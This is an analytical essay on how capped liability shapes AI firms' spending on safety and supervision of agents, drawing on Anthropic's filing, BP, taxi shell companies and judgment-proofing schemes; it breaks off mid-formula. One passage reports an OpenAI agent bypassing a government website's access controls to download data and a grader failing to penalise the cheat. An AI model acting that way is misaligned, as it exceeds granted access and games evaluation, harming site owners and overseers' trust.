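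Suppose Anthropic failed with $122 billion in cash and a $125 billion judgment against it. If its suppliers could rent the capacity to someone else at the same price, they would have little to claim, and the victims could recover almost everything. If the suppliers could claim the full $441 billion in commitments that Anthropic can't cancel, the victims would get about $27 billion. The actual recovery would fall between these amounts, and would probably be lower if the accident had also reduced demand for AI.

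The people who control a company may not be the ones who lose money when it fails. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held by a company the co-founders set up, that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and another class of shares that lets a trust elect a majority of the board. Neither carries any right to Anthropic's money. By design, the trustees have no financial interest in the company, and the founders would lose money in a disaster only through their other shares. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh the interests of the people its conduct affects. A model in which owners care only about money therefore fits Anthropic imperfectly, and it is hard to predict whether trustees with no money at stake will be more or less careful than owners.

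OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. Parekh reports that investors expect its share sale in 2027.

### Harms from $125 billion to $16 trillion

A $20 billion judgment is small compared with the disasters that worry most writers on the subject. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses as reference points the $125 billion of damage from Hurricane Katrina and the estimated $16 trillion that Covid-19 cost the United States. Baker quotes a hypothetical case from Dean Ball, an AI policy writer whose move to OpenAI was announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. In it, someone uses an Anthropic model to carry out a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage when the company is worth $800 billion.

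The table compares these sums with Anthropic's cash and with the lower end of its expected valuation.

| Harm | Share that $122 billion in cash would cover | Owners' $1.8 trillion stake as a share of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trout's test, $20 billion | all | more than all |
| Hurricane Katrina, $125 billion | 98% | more than all |
| Ball's cyberattack, $5 trillion | 2.4% | 36% |
| Covid-19 in the US, $16 trillion | 0.8% | 11% |

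In the cyberattack row, whether the owners would take full care depends on which figure is used for their stake. Under the negligence rule, the formula used for the example firm has owners taking full care once their stake reaches about 37% of the harm. Anthropic's owners would fall just short of that threshold with a stake of $1.8 trillion and would pass it with $2 trillion. In either case, the victims would recover only a few cents per dollar of harm. A court might also decide that the attacker, not the developer, was responsible for some or all of the damage.

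### What BP paid for Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil from BP's well flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. A federal statute limited BP's liability to $75 million in damages, plus cleanup costs. In October BP told a court it would waive the limit, Claims Journal (2010) reported. It had already set up a $20 billion compensation fund under pressure from the Obama administration.

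The spill cost BP $61.6 billion by the company's final estimate, reported in Claims Journal (2016). A good part of this went to the clean-up, which was never subject to the $75 million limit. BP had spent $14 billion on the response by early 2012, according to Insurance Journal (2012). But the damages alone were many times the limit. The Interior Department's *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP* (2015) values the civil settlement with governments at $20.8 billion, which includes penalties as well as damages.

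BP probably gave up little when it waived the statutory limit, which does not protect a company guilty of gross negligence. A federal court found BP grossly negligent in 2014. BP also had a business in the Gulf to protect. A firm that expects profitable years ahead may pay far more than the law's stated maximum if the government can threaten those profits. An assessor who had entered $75 million as BP's cap would have greatly underestimated what it could lose.

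BP could pay partly because the settlement gave it until 2030 to cover a $5.5 billion penalty (Fortune, 2015), so some of the money could come from later income. When a firm survives, victims get access to its future profits, which a bankrupt firm may not have.

Tax deductions reduced the cost to BP from about $62 billion to $44 billion, so the owners lost less than the full amount. The public bore the other $17.6 billion through lost tax. Brookings (2016) suggests the harm could be far above $62 billion, depending on what one counts.

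BP's owners had tens of billions of dollars at stake when the well blew out. One accident proves little, since some happen even to firms that take efficient care. But a court found that BP had been grossly negligent, which is hard to explain by its owners having too little to lose.

### How much the cap explains

Friedman treats the cap as one of three main reasons AI developers spend too little on safety, along with competition and slow regulators. Friedman proposes making the other developers pay what a bankrupt one can't. According to Trout, the law professor Gabriel Weil presents the cap as the industry's main distortion. Trout argued the same in 2024, but reports being surprised to have since reached a different conclusion.

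Trout now thinks other pressures matter as much or more, the first being the race for market share. Developers believe that whoever builds the most capable systems first will win an enormous market, so they put money and staff where these bring an advantage. This doesn't threaten safety work that customers notice, such as stopping a model from inventing facts. But work on rare disasters brings no sales, and a competitor that skips it gets ahead. Anthropic's filing offers some support for this view. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned that added safety testing could hurt its competitive position, and Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

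The second pressure on owners is the need to keep the firm in business. Trout draws on a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric (2017), in which a firm can fail because of an accident or because it runs out of money. If accidents are the main threat, owners may take more than the efficient amount of care to protect their future profits. If running out of money is the main threat, each dollar spent on safety brings failure closer, and owners take even less care than they would under the cap alone.

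Suppose the example firm is short of money, and every $10 million it spends on care raises its chance of failing this year by one percentage point. The owners have $500 million at stake, so that added risk costs them $5 million, bringing the total cost of each $10 million of care to $15 million. They would cut their spending on care from $18.3 million to about $10.2 million, and the accident risk would rise from 4% to 6%.

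The third is overconfidence. Founders of start-ups tend to be optimists, and the developer most willing to build powerful agents quickly is likely to underestimate the danger most. When accidents are rare, this mistake goes uncorrected for years. Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that managers also tend to put extreme risks out of mind, so liability deters them only weakly.

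Trout also objects that the standard model counts only a firm's current assets and ignores its future profits. This is a fair criticism of how people often apply the model, but an assessor can correct the error by including future profits in the owners' stake, as in the fifth step. The owners of the large developers then have a great deal to lose, so the cap is a weaker explanation for any carelessness on their part.

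Trout also argues, less convincingly, from a thought experiment. He expects that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion, in case of an accident. But the cap model also predicts little change, because raising the owners' stake from $300 billion to $320 billion is an increase of under 7%. If care worked as it does at the example firm, the owners would spend only about $1.3 million more on it. A firm with $500 million would be a better test, because adding $20 billion would greatly increase what its owners could lose.

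Much of the disagreement comes from the size of the harm each writer has in mind. Alphabet could pay for a $20 billion harm, so it is not judgment-proof at that scale, and if it is careless, the cause must be something other than the cap. Every developer is judgment-proof against Friedman's $16 trillion, so the cap must weaken its owners' incentives, even if other things weaken them too. The example firm runs agents on other companies' systems and has little money, so for a business like it the cap matters even in fairly ordinary accidents.

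One company's accident can damage the reputation of its whole industry. Ortutay reports that Anthropic tells investors a serious incident at any leading developer could hurt it, and Trout notes that the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima damaged companies that had nothing to do with them. A careless developer therefore puts its competitors' future profits at risk as well as its own, but does not pay for their losses.

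### Bailouts, and harms that would kill the owners

Owners have less to lose if they expect a government to rescue them. Trout sets two conditions for a rescue: the disaster must be large enough to force an emergency response, and the industry must seem too important to the economy or to national security to let it fail. The second condition looks more likely to be met each year. If the example firm's owners expected a 50% chance of a rescue that let them keep their shares, their effective stake would be $250 million. They would spend about $4.5 million on care, and the accident risk would be 8% instead of 4%.

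A government rescue that compensates victims but lets the shareholders lose everything doesn't change how much the owners can lose. The public might also demand punishment. Trout notes that a severe regulatory backlash is to some extent an alternative to a bailout, and a backlash would increase what owners lose.

Some harms are so large that liability stops working. Levine (2025), in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*, observes that if AI wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to sue. The cap on the owners' losses would not matter, since they would die too. From society's point of view, they still have too little reason to prevent extinction, because they count only their own losses. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the politician Andrew Leigh says that extinction would also destroy the welfare of all future generations, and that protection against it is a global public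 good, which countries tend to leave to one another to provide.

The case for Trout's view is strongest here. Friedman reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at between 10% and 25%. People who believe this and build the technology anyway can't be relying on limited liability to protect them. Friedman quotes Musk as saying that he held back on AI and humanoid robots because he feared the consequences, then decided that they were coming whether he took part or not. Someone who thinks this way sees little benefit in stopping alone, however much he stands to lose.

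### Evidence that would separate the explanations

An observer can't tell from the size of a safety budget whether the owner's losses are capped or the owner underestimates the risk. Under strict liability, an owner who can lose only a tenth of the harm spends exactly as much on safety as one who can lose all of it but believes the risk is a tenth of its true size. For the $10 billion accident, both spend $32.2 million.

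How a firm divides the budget between prevention and containment would be more informative. If it tested thoroughly but neglected emergency shutdown and access limits, that would suggest the cap was responsible, because the cap discourages containment more than prevention. Overconfident owners would neglect both prevention and containment. A firm in a race would cut whatever delays its next release and keep measures of either kind that cause little delay, such as backups.

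Comparing rich and poor developers would also help. If the cap is the main problem, developers with trillions at stake should be visibly more careful about hundred-billion-dollar harms than start-ups are. Trout cites reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or finished them only after releasing a model. For firms that could easily pay for such harms, this is evidence against the cap as the explanation. Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to get more priority, and fewer of them said "much more" when the examples included everyday harms such as biased decisions. Trout takes this as a sign that firms neglect catastrophes in particular. That may be so, but we would expect such neglect from either the cap or the race, so the survey doesn't show which is responsible.

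Anthropic's growth provides a rough natural experiment. The value of its owners' stake rose about thirtyfold between early 2025 and October 2026, which should have made them much more careful about very large harms if the cap theory is right. A rise in safety spending over that period would not prove the theory, because Anthropic's models also became more capable and the company came under closer scrutiny. But if spending did not rise, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

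Two other events would help show why developers neglect safety. A near miss that costs a developer nothing should change the behaviour of owners who had underestimated the risk, but not of owners who understood it and knew they would not have to pay. If a law slowed every developer equally, firms that had neglected safety only because they were racing competitors should spend more on it, while firms that neglected it because their owners' losses are capped would have no new reason to.

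## Spotting arrangements that lower the cap

Owners can often choose how much they stand to lose. The example firm's owners have $500 million at stake because they have left that much in a single company with no debt. With a loan or some legal paperwork, they could run the same agents for the same clients but leave victims much less to collect. Che and Spier (2008), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, study firms that do this deliberately.

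In the 1990s, New York taxi owners used debt and small companies to limit what accident victims could collect. A medallion, the licence to run a cab, was worth about $275,000, and most cabs had minimal insurance. Owners borrowed so much against their medallions that little was left for victims who won in court, and large fleets split into companies with two or three medallions each. In an earlier version of their 2005 paper, Che and Spier mention a man whom a 1992 accident left permanently disabled. A jury awarded him $3.2 million, and he settled for $132,000.

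### Borrowing against the assets and paying out the cash

Secured lenders, who hold collateral, collect before accident victims in a bankruptcy. Che and Spier show how this affects care with a hypothetical taxi owner who must borrow $300 to buy a medallion. The medallion keeps its value, and the cab earns another $200. An accident would do $1,000 of harm. Its probability is 20%, or 10% if the owner takes care, which burdens the owner as much as losing $18 would. Taking care is well worth it because it prevents $100 of expected harm.

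The owner's choice depends on the loan:

1. **A secured loan of $300.** The lender is sure of repayment and charges no interest. After an accident, the lender takes the medallion, the victims take the $200, and the owner loses $200. Care saves the owner $20 on average and costs $18, so the owner takes care.
2. **A loan of $300 that ranks behind the victims.** The lender would lose everything in an accident, so it demands about $333 even from a careful owner. That leaves the owner with $167 to lose. Care now saves only $16.70, and the owner skips it.
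3. **A secured loan of $500.** The owner borrows against the future earnings as well as the medallion, and spends or hides the extra $200. An accident then costs the owner nothing, so the owner takes no care and the victims collect nothing.

The owner likes the $500 loan best. Counting the effort saved, it leaves the owner $38 better off than the secured $300 loan does, but it leaves the victims $120 worse off on average. In Che and Spier's full model, an unregulated owner always borrows the whole value of the business and takes no care, even if, without the debt, the business could have paid for any accident it might cause.

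Secured debt is therefore not a bad sign in itself. A secured loan that only pays for equipment the business needs can leave owners with more to lose than a more expensive unsecured loan would. Che and Spier propose ranking secured lenders ahead of victims up to a fixed limit ($300 here) and behind them for anything above it.

The harm comes from borrowing more than the business needs and then getting rid of the cash. Schwarcz, in *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing* (1999), stresses the second step, because victims can collect any cash the company keeps. The 2005 version of Che and Spier's paper lists ways to dispose of the cash, including paying dividends, buying back shares, raising salaries, and buying a house that state law protects from creditors.

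Suppose the example firm borrows $400 million against its $500 million of assets and pays the money to its owners. Its balance sheet still shows $500 million of assets, but the owners now have only $100 million at stake. They would spend on care only if they had at least $200 million at stake, so they spend nothing, and the risk of the $10 billion accident rises from 4% to 10%. Their expected cost falls from $38.3 million to $10 million, while the expected harm rises from $400 million to $1 billion.

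Courts can sometimes recover a dividend that left a company unable to pay its debts. That helps victims less if the accident happens years after the payment.

### Dividing the business into thin companies

The owners could instead split the firm into ten companies, each with $50 million and a tenth of the agents. Any of the ten could still cause the $10 billion accident. Suppose each has a tenth of the original risk and can reduce it at a tenth of the original cost. The threshold for taking care is still $200 million, so all ten companies spend nothing.

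The chance that at least one of the ten companies causes the accident is then almost 10%, up from 4%. The victims could collect $50 million, or 0.5% of their losses, and the owners would keep the other nine companies. Anyone who read only the group's combined accounts would still see $500 million.

The best-known American case on this structure is *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966). A pedestrian hit by a cab sued Carlton, a shareholder in ten taxi companies, each with two cabs and the minimum $10,000 of insurance per cab. Courts can hold a company's owners personally liable in cases of abuse, but New York's highest court held that dividing up a fleet and buying only the minimum insurance was not enough to make Carlton pay. The majority reasoned that if the minimum was too low, the legislature should raise it.

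Shipowners commonly put each vessel in its own company, so that a claim over one ship doesn't reach the rest of the fleet. Large corporations also put their riskier operations in subsidiaries. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court confirmed that a parent is not liable for a subsidiary's pollution merely because it controls the subsidiary.

### Leaving dangerous work to small contractors

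A firm can also pay an independent company to do its most dangerous work. If the contractor is small, its owners have little to lose, and the firm may owe nothing for an accident. Che and Spier report a related move by the French oil company Elf Aquitaine, which decided after an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico to give up ownership of its oil before it was shipped to American refineries.

The main evidence that liability encourages such arrangements comes from Ringleb and Wiggins's *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (1990), a study of hazards such as toxic substances at work, which may cause disease only many years later. The eventual claims can be very large, and the delay gives a company time to arrange its affairs. In a later book chapter, Ringleb and Wiggins explain that changes to the liability rules in the early 1970s gave firms a new reason to move hazardous work elsewhere.

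Ringleb and Wiggins used a regression to analyse how many small firms entered different parts of the US economy between 1967 and 1980. In *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, Alberini and Austin (1998) summarise Ringleb and Wiggins's finding that small manufacturers entered in especially large numbers where firms could owe workers most for long-term illness. According to Che and Spier, Ringleb and Wiggins attributed a 20% increase in the number of small corporations to large corporations outsourcing risky work.

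The study counted new firms, so it shows where they appeared but not why. Later work gave mixed results. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) compared states with different liability laws for hazardous waste and found that smaller firms were associated with more pollution releases in states with strict liability. This suggests that smaller firms had specialised in riskier processes, though there were not necessarily more of them. Che and Spier also cite a 2002 study by Richard Brooks, who found that oil companies brought more of their operations in-house as liability for spills increased, perhaps to gain more control over safety.

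Liability may therefore push dangerous work towards small firms in some industries and away from them in others. The 20% figure is too uncertain to apply to AI companies.

### Moving claims into a company that files for bankruptcy

Some companies restructure after victims have already sued, using a maneuver lawyers call the Texas two-step. Texas law allows a company to divide in two and decide which part gets the assets and which gets the debts. The part with the debts can then file for bankruptcy, which normally stops the lawsuits against it.

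In 2021, when tens of thousands of people claimed that its talc powder had given them cancer, Johnson & Johnson moved the claims to a new company, LTL Management, which filed for bankruptcy within days. In January 2023 a federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed because LTL was not in financial distress. Johnson & Johnson had agreed to fund it, and the court valued that support at about $61.5 billion. LTL filed again within hours of the formal dismissal that April, and a judge dismissed the second case in July.

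The third attempt used another new company, Red River Talc, and offered the claimants about $9 billion. On 31 March 2025 a bankruptcy judge in Texas rejected the plan, citing problems with the claimants' vote and with the legal protection the plan gave to other companies. Johnson & Johnson said it would not appeal and would fight the claims in the ordinary courts.

Johnson & Johnson could have paid much more than it offered, and its funding agreement kept some of its wealth within the claimants' reach. It wanted to use bankruptcy to get a single settlement that would bind every claimant and end the jury trials. Other companies have had more success. Georgia-Pacific put its asbestos claims into a company called Bestwall, which filed for bankruptcy in North Carolina in 2017, and the courts there refused to dismiss the case. So even when an AI company has a rich parent, an assessor should not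 assume that victims will be able to sue the parent on ordinary terms after a disaster.

### Why liability did not die

In *The Death of Liability* (1996), the law professor LoPucki predicted that nearly everyone would eventually use such arrangements. LoPucki compares the liability system to a poker game in which players can win without putting any chips in the pot. Keeping assets out of reach of judgments used to require expensive record-keeping, but computers had made it cheap. Some large businesses had already started doing this, and LoPucki expected competition to force others to follow.

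Schwarcz quotes LoPucki's example of a "Zero-Asset Exxon", in which the oil company sells everything it owns to separate companies, pays the proceeds to its shareholders and leases everything back. It operates as before but owns nothing that a victim could collect.

White, in *Corporate judgment proofing* (1998), tested the prediction against the accounts of almost all American public companies and found no evidence for it. According to Schwarcz's summary, secured debt was not growing as a share of assets, and the median company's assets stayed at about 1.75 times its liabilities. Companies carried about as much liability insurance in 1995 as in 1981. White also looked at 22 randomly chosen companies in risky businesses and found no significant trend towards more subsidiaries.

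A later study, Listokin's *Is Secured Debt Used to Redistribute Value from Tort Claimants in Bankruptcy?* (2008), compared public companies that faced very large injury claims, such as tobacco and asbestos firms, with similar companies that did not. The companies facing these claims had less secured debt than the others. If firms used secured debt to escape victims' claims, these companies should have had more of it, because they had the most to gain. Asbestos companies one year from bankruptcy had considerably less secured debt than the average company at that stage.

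Kellogg Insight's *For Corporations, Secured Debt Is Out* (2024) reports that secured debt has also become rarer among corporations generally, falling from 98.5% of the debt they issued in 1900 to just under 5% in the early 2000s.

Schwarcz offers reasons why large companies hold back from such schemes. Selling assets can trigger tax on the gain, at a federal rate of 35% in 1999, and bad publicity is also costly. An unrelated company that helps will want payment for its trouble and the legal risk. A parent and its subsidiary can cooperate more cheaply, but Schwarcz argues that existing law already restrains them.

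White's evidence misses what matters most for the example firm. The accounts combine each parent with its subsidiaries, so they would not show whether a business had divided itself into thinly capitalized companies. White concentrated on public companies, partly because few private ones, in White's view, could do enough harm to be a serious social problem. White also argued that a company must normally be large and own a lot to do great damage, but Schwarcz pointed out that a company can lease what it uses.

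That flaw is serious for AI because the example firm needs few assets of its own to run agents on thousands of other companies' systems. Small businesses that fail also differ from the public companies in White's data. In a sample of business bankruptcies that Che and Spier cite, 61.2% of the debt was secured. LoPucki was wrong about large public companies in the period these studies cover, but that is little reassurance about a small AI start-up.

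### Thin companies that run a rich developer's model

Many AI businesses pay a large developer a fee to use its model, then sell a service built on it. The smaller company deals with clients and may own very little. LoPucki described a similar structure as common to almost all judgment proofing, in which one company creates the risk, another holds the assets, and a contract connects them.

This arrangement can come about without anyone planning it to avoid liability. Most of the costs that Schwarcz lists also don't arise, because nobody has to sell any assets and the developer was going to rent out its model anyway.

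Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, describe the problem in AI legal advice. Start-ups with limited funds can serve thousands of people cheaply, so one systematic error could do more damage than the company could pay for. If a faulty answer about a filing deadline cost 10,000 users $20,000 each, their losses would total $200 million.

Many of these companies also disclaim liability in their terms of service and describe what they sell as legal information or self-help. The disclaimer can bind only the people who accepted the terms, so others can still sue.

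A developer may also require business customers to reimburse it for claims that arise from their use of its model, but a customer can reimburse only what it can pay. If a court held a rich developer liable for the $10 billion accident, the example firm could reimburse at most $500 million, and the developer's owners would bear the rest. These clauses can shift ordinary claims onto small customers, but they do little to protect a rich developer that is itself liable for a catastrophe.

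### Companies without owners and AI systems without assets

Thinly capitalized AI companies already exist, but companies that no human owns and AI systems that are liable in their own right are still mostly ideas in law journals.

In 2015 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American law might already allow a company with no human members. A person would set up a limited liability company, write rules that bind it to a program's decisions, put money into it, and then resign as its only member. Critics reply that many states dissolve a company that goes for long without members, and courts have hardly tested the idea.

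In "Algorithmic Entities" (2018), LoPucki warned that criminals might use such companies and doubted that governments would stop them, because states and countries compete for companies' registration fees.

If a company had no owners and was run by a program, victims could still collect whatever the company held, but no owner would lose anything. How much the company spent on care would depend on what the program was built to pursue. If the example firm had no owners and its program valued the company's survival at $500 million, it would spend $18.3 million on care, the same as the owners do now. If the program gave no weight to survival, it would have no financial reason to spend anything on care.

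Legal personhood would go further and make the AI system itself the defendant. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, found no jurisdiction that has granted it to an AI system. They distinguish two kinds of personhood a future system might receive. Corporate personhood is a legal device for arranging liability among people, while the personhood of a human being recognises rights the person has by nature.

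In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The Commission never proposed such a law.

Deterrence depends on whether the AI system has any money and whether anyone else remains liable. If a system with no assets took over the example firm's liability, the owners would lose nothing in an accident and would spend nothing on care. The owners would still have $500 million at stake if the system were liable alongside the firm.

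### What an assessor can look up

Most of these arrangements leave traces in public registers, company accounts or contracts that the firm can be asked to produce.

| Where to look | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Public register of secured loans | Lenders have claims on nearly everything the firm owns |
| Cash-flow statement | A large dividend or share buyback soon after the firm borrowed |
| Separate accounts of each subsidiary | The company that runs the agents has little money, while a related company owns the cash, software or computers |
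| Client contracts | The company that signs them has few assets, and no parent guarantees its debts |
| Insurance policies | The policy does not cover the company that runs the agents, or its limit is far below the possible harm |
| Contractor agreements | A small outside company runs the riskiest agents |
| Terms with the model's developer | The firm has promised to reimburse claims that it could never pay |
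| Merger and division records | A recent split put the assets in one company and the lawsuits in another |
| Ownership records | The chain of owners ends without a person or a company that has money |

One of these signs alone may mean little. Large groups have subsidiaries for ordinary reasons such as tax and foreign licensing rules, and a growing business may borrow heavily to buy equipment. It is more worrying if the company that runs the agents has little money, the rest of the group has plenty, and nobody in the group has guaranteed that company's debts.

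An assessor should find out which company the victims would sue, and then measure what its owners could lose from that company alone. After the ten-way split, the example firm's owners could lose only $50 million this way. If the parent signed a binding guarantee that made the whole group's assets available to pay claims against any of the ten companies, they could again lose $500 million.

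## Predicting how owners with capped losses supervise AI agents

Supervising agents is a form of care that costs money, so owners with little at stake will pay for too little of it. How far they fall short depends partly on what the agents themselves can lose. Employees can lose their jobs, and the economic theory of supervision relies heavily on that fact.

### How liability makes a firm control its employees

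Suppose a haulage company's driver has $20,000 in savings and a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million crash. If only the driver were liable, the victims would bear $980,000 of the loss. Sykes (1984), in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*, points out that the company and the driver profit jointly from this. Here their gain averages $9,800 a year, which they can divide through the driver's wages. The company might even prefer drivers with no savings.

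Vicarious liability removes this gain by making the company pay for crashes. The company then wants careful drivers, but whether it gets them depends on how much of the driving it can observe.

If the company can cheaply observe its employees' work, it can give orders and dismiss anyone who disobeys. If it sees only accidents, the threat of dismissal is much weaker. Suppose losing the job would cost an employee $50,000. Skipping a safety check saves the employee effort worth $2,000 a year and adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident. If the company dismisses people only after accidents, skipping the check costs the employee $500 on average, so the employee skips it. If random inspections have a 10% chance of catching the employee, skipping the check costs at least $5,000 on average, so the employee does it.

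Employees can't pay heavy fines, so a company that can't observe them well may instead raise their pay to make the job more valuable to them. Shavell (1997), in *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability*, gives the example of a nuclear plant operator whose mistake could cause hundreds of millions of dollars in injuries. The market wage is $50,000, but the plant may do better to pay $70,000, because an operator with a better job to lose will be more careful. Society might prefer a wage of $120,000, because the extra pay is a cost to the firm but only a transfer for society.

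Sykes doubted that firms often overpay employees for this reason and suggested checking whether they do. Sykes also said vicarious liability could make employees *less* careful. If each employee exposes the firm to lawsuits, the firm may offer lower wages, which leaves employees with less to lose. Sykes thought the effect was probably small.

This works fully only if the company and the employee can together pay for the harm. Suppose the example firm considers paying an engineer $20,000 more to review its agents' work attentively. A firm that had to pay the full $10 billion for an accident would spend the extra $20,000 if doing so lowered the accident risk by 0.0002 percentage points. The example firm's owners can lose only $500 million, so they would want a reduction twenty times as large.

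### Why a firm may avoid watching too closely

Vicarious liability can also give firms a reason to supervise less. Firms are generally liable for harm caused by their employees but not by independent contractors, and a worker's legal status depends largely on who controls the work. *Beyond Master-Servant* (Arlen and MacLeod 2005) argues that this discourages firms from taking direct control, even when that would prevent harm efficiently, and encourages them to hire contractors who can't pay damages. A firm that buys finished work from a small AI company may know little about how that company checks its agents, and may be safer from lawsuits as a result.

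Another problem is that supervision creates evidence. Kraakman's survey *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998) describes work by Jennifer Arlen and others on firms that monitor too little because the results could help someone sue them.

Suppose a free logging system would let the example firm cut its accident risk from 4% to 2%, but would also raise the victims' chance of proving their case from 40% to 90%. Without logs, the owners expect to lose $8 million (4% × 40% × $500 million). With logs, they expect to lose $9 million (2% × 90% × $500 million). They would refuse the system, although it would prevent $200 million of expected harm. Owners rich enough to pay for the whole accident would refuse it too, so a bigger stake doesn't solve this problem.

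Kraakman discusses one possible solution, making firms liable for failing to monitor. A missing log would then count against the firm. That rule alone wouldn't make a firm pay for accidents that happen despite good monitoring, so Arlen and Kraakman propose combining it with some strict liability.

### What changes when the agent is software

A firm can retrain an AI agent, restrict it or switch it off, but it can't cut the agent's pay or end its career. There is no equivalent of the nuclear operator's extra $20,000, and the agent has no savings that a court could take.

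Pommey (2026), in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers*, shows that how the law splits a penalty between a firm and its agent matters when the agent may be unable to pay. If both can pay, they can undo the split by contract. Otherwise, part of any penalty placed on the agent may go unpaid, so the firm has less reason to prevent accidents. The regulator in Pommey's model, who wants as few accidents as possible, therefore puts the whole penalty on the firm. The result can change if the agent has most of the bargaining power, which is hardly true of today's AI agents.

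Suppose a court assigned the AI agent 40% of the liability for a $300 million accident and made the firm pay only the rest. The firm would owe $180 million, and the other $120 million would go unpaid. For the $10 billion accident, the same split wouldn't change what the firm pays, because its $6 billion share would still be far more than it has.

An employee obeys partly to avoid being fired, whereas an AI agent follows instructions only as well as it has been trained to. Developers train a model by scoring its attempts at tasks and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Like paying a bonus for results without watching the work, this can reward a bad method that produces a good result.

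*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a June 2026 case in which an OpenAI agent got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data without permission. The automated grader that scored the agent's work did not consistently mark this as wrong. Forlini reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks OpenAI's training rewarded agents for successful cheating, since an agent still gets the reward when the grader doesn't notice the cheat.

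A firm can record every step a software agent takes, which it can't do with a driver on the road. But a person or another AI system still has to read and judge the records. Liability can get that work funded only by influencing the people and companies that train, run or use the agent, and most of them have limited assets or limited liability.

Sometimes a developer and a small client company both affect how safe an agent is. Pommey also models two partners in this position, either of whom might be unable to pay. They write their contract so that whichever partner owes less holds the money after an accident. If the law penalized only the small company, they would leave the profits with the developer. The best rule in the model splits the penalty almost equally, with somewhat more on the partner who is likely to be richer.

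### When owners would leave the agents unreviewed

Suppose the example firm's owners can run their agents for a year in one of two ways. If people review every important action, the agents earn $100 million for certain. Without review, the agents work faster and have a 95% chance of earning $200 million and a 5% chance of earning nothing and causing the $10 billion accident.

For the owners, the unreviewed agents are worth:

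0.95 × $200 million − 0.05 × $500 million = $165 million

That is better than $100 million, so they skip the review. For society as a whole, the same choice is worth:

0.95 × $200 million − 0.05 × $10 billion = −$310 million

The $475 million difference is the expected harm that the owners would not have to pay for. They would prefer to review the agents only if they had more than $1.8 billion at stake.

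With $500 million at stake, these owners would leave the agents unreviewed at any accident risk below about 14%, though society would want the review once the risk passed 1%. The owners' calculation would be the same if the possible harm were $10 trillion instead of $10 billion.

The prediction is less bleak for real firms because they have more than two options. A firm can review only the riskiest actions, such as deleting data or changing who has access to a system. Suppose these make up a tenth of all actions but account for nine-tenths of the accident risk, and reviewing them reduces the year's possible earnings from $200 million to $190 million.

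| Share of actions reviewed | Earnings if no accident | Accident risk | Value to the owners | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | 5% | $165 million | −$310 million |
| Riskiest 10% | $190 million | 0.5% | $187 million | $139 million |
| Riskiest 30% | $170 million | 0.1% | $169 million | $160 million |
| All | $100 million | 0% | $100 million | $100 million |

The owners now choose to review the riskiest tenth of the actions, which makes them and everyone else better off. Society would benefit from more review, but the owners would need about $4.8 billion at stake to prefer reviewing 30%.

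So a firm with a low cap will probably still supervise its agents, reviewing whatever is cheap to check and likely to go wrong. The gaps will be in expensive checks against rare accidents. An assessor can look for them by asking which actions an agent can take without approval and how much harm the worst of those could do.

### Why owners gain from risk

Finance has a standard way to describe this position. A call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price. Shareholders of a firm with debts hold something similar. If the firm is worth more than it owes, they can pay the debts and keep the rest, and if it is worth less, they can walk away. They receive:

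the larger of (assets − debts) and zero

Accident damages are one more debt. An option becomes more valuable as the possible outcomes spread further apart, because its holder benefits from the good outcomes and avoids the worst of the bad ones.

Suppose that one way of running the agents has a 10% chance of causing $500 million of harm, and another has a 0.5% chance of causing $10 billion. The expected harm is $50 million either way. But if the owners' losses are capped at $500 million, they expect to lose $50 million in the first case and only $2.5 million in the second. They would spend up to $47.5 million to switch from the first to the second, even though society would gain nothing.

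In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) applied the idea to companies that borrow. Once a company has a loan, its owners can gain by switching to a riskier project, because the lender bears much of the loss if the project fails. Lenders can protect themselves against this in the terms of the loan, but accident victims can't.

Owners are most tempted to leave agents unreviewed when their firm is close to failing. Suppose that after a bad year the example firm has $500 million of assets and owes lenders $650 million, due in twelve months. If it reviews its agents and earns $100 million, it will have $600 million, too little to pay the debt, and the owners will get nothing. If it doesn't review them, it has a 95% chance of ending the year with $700 million, which would leave the owners $50 million after paying the debt.

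These owners would gamble at almost any odds. Even if the unreviewed agents had a 90% chance of causing the accident, the owners would get $5 million on average, compared with nothing if they were careful. Lenders might step in first, if their contract allowed it and they knew what the firm was doing.

The managers of a failing firm may also have little reason to protect it. Kraakman cites research on executives who mislead investors to save their jobs when their firm is likely to go bankrupt. Making the firm liable may do little to deter these executives, which is one argument for making them pay personally.

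### When the worst accidents account for most of the harm

Accidents range from minor losses to catastrophes, and the average harm may depend mostly on the rarest cases.

Suppose every accident does at least $10 million of damage, and that the chance of the damage, H, exceeding some larger amount, h, is:

P(H > h) = (10 / h)^a

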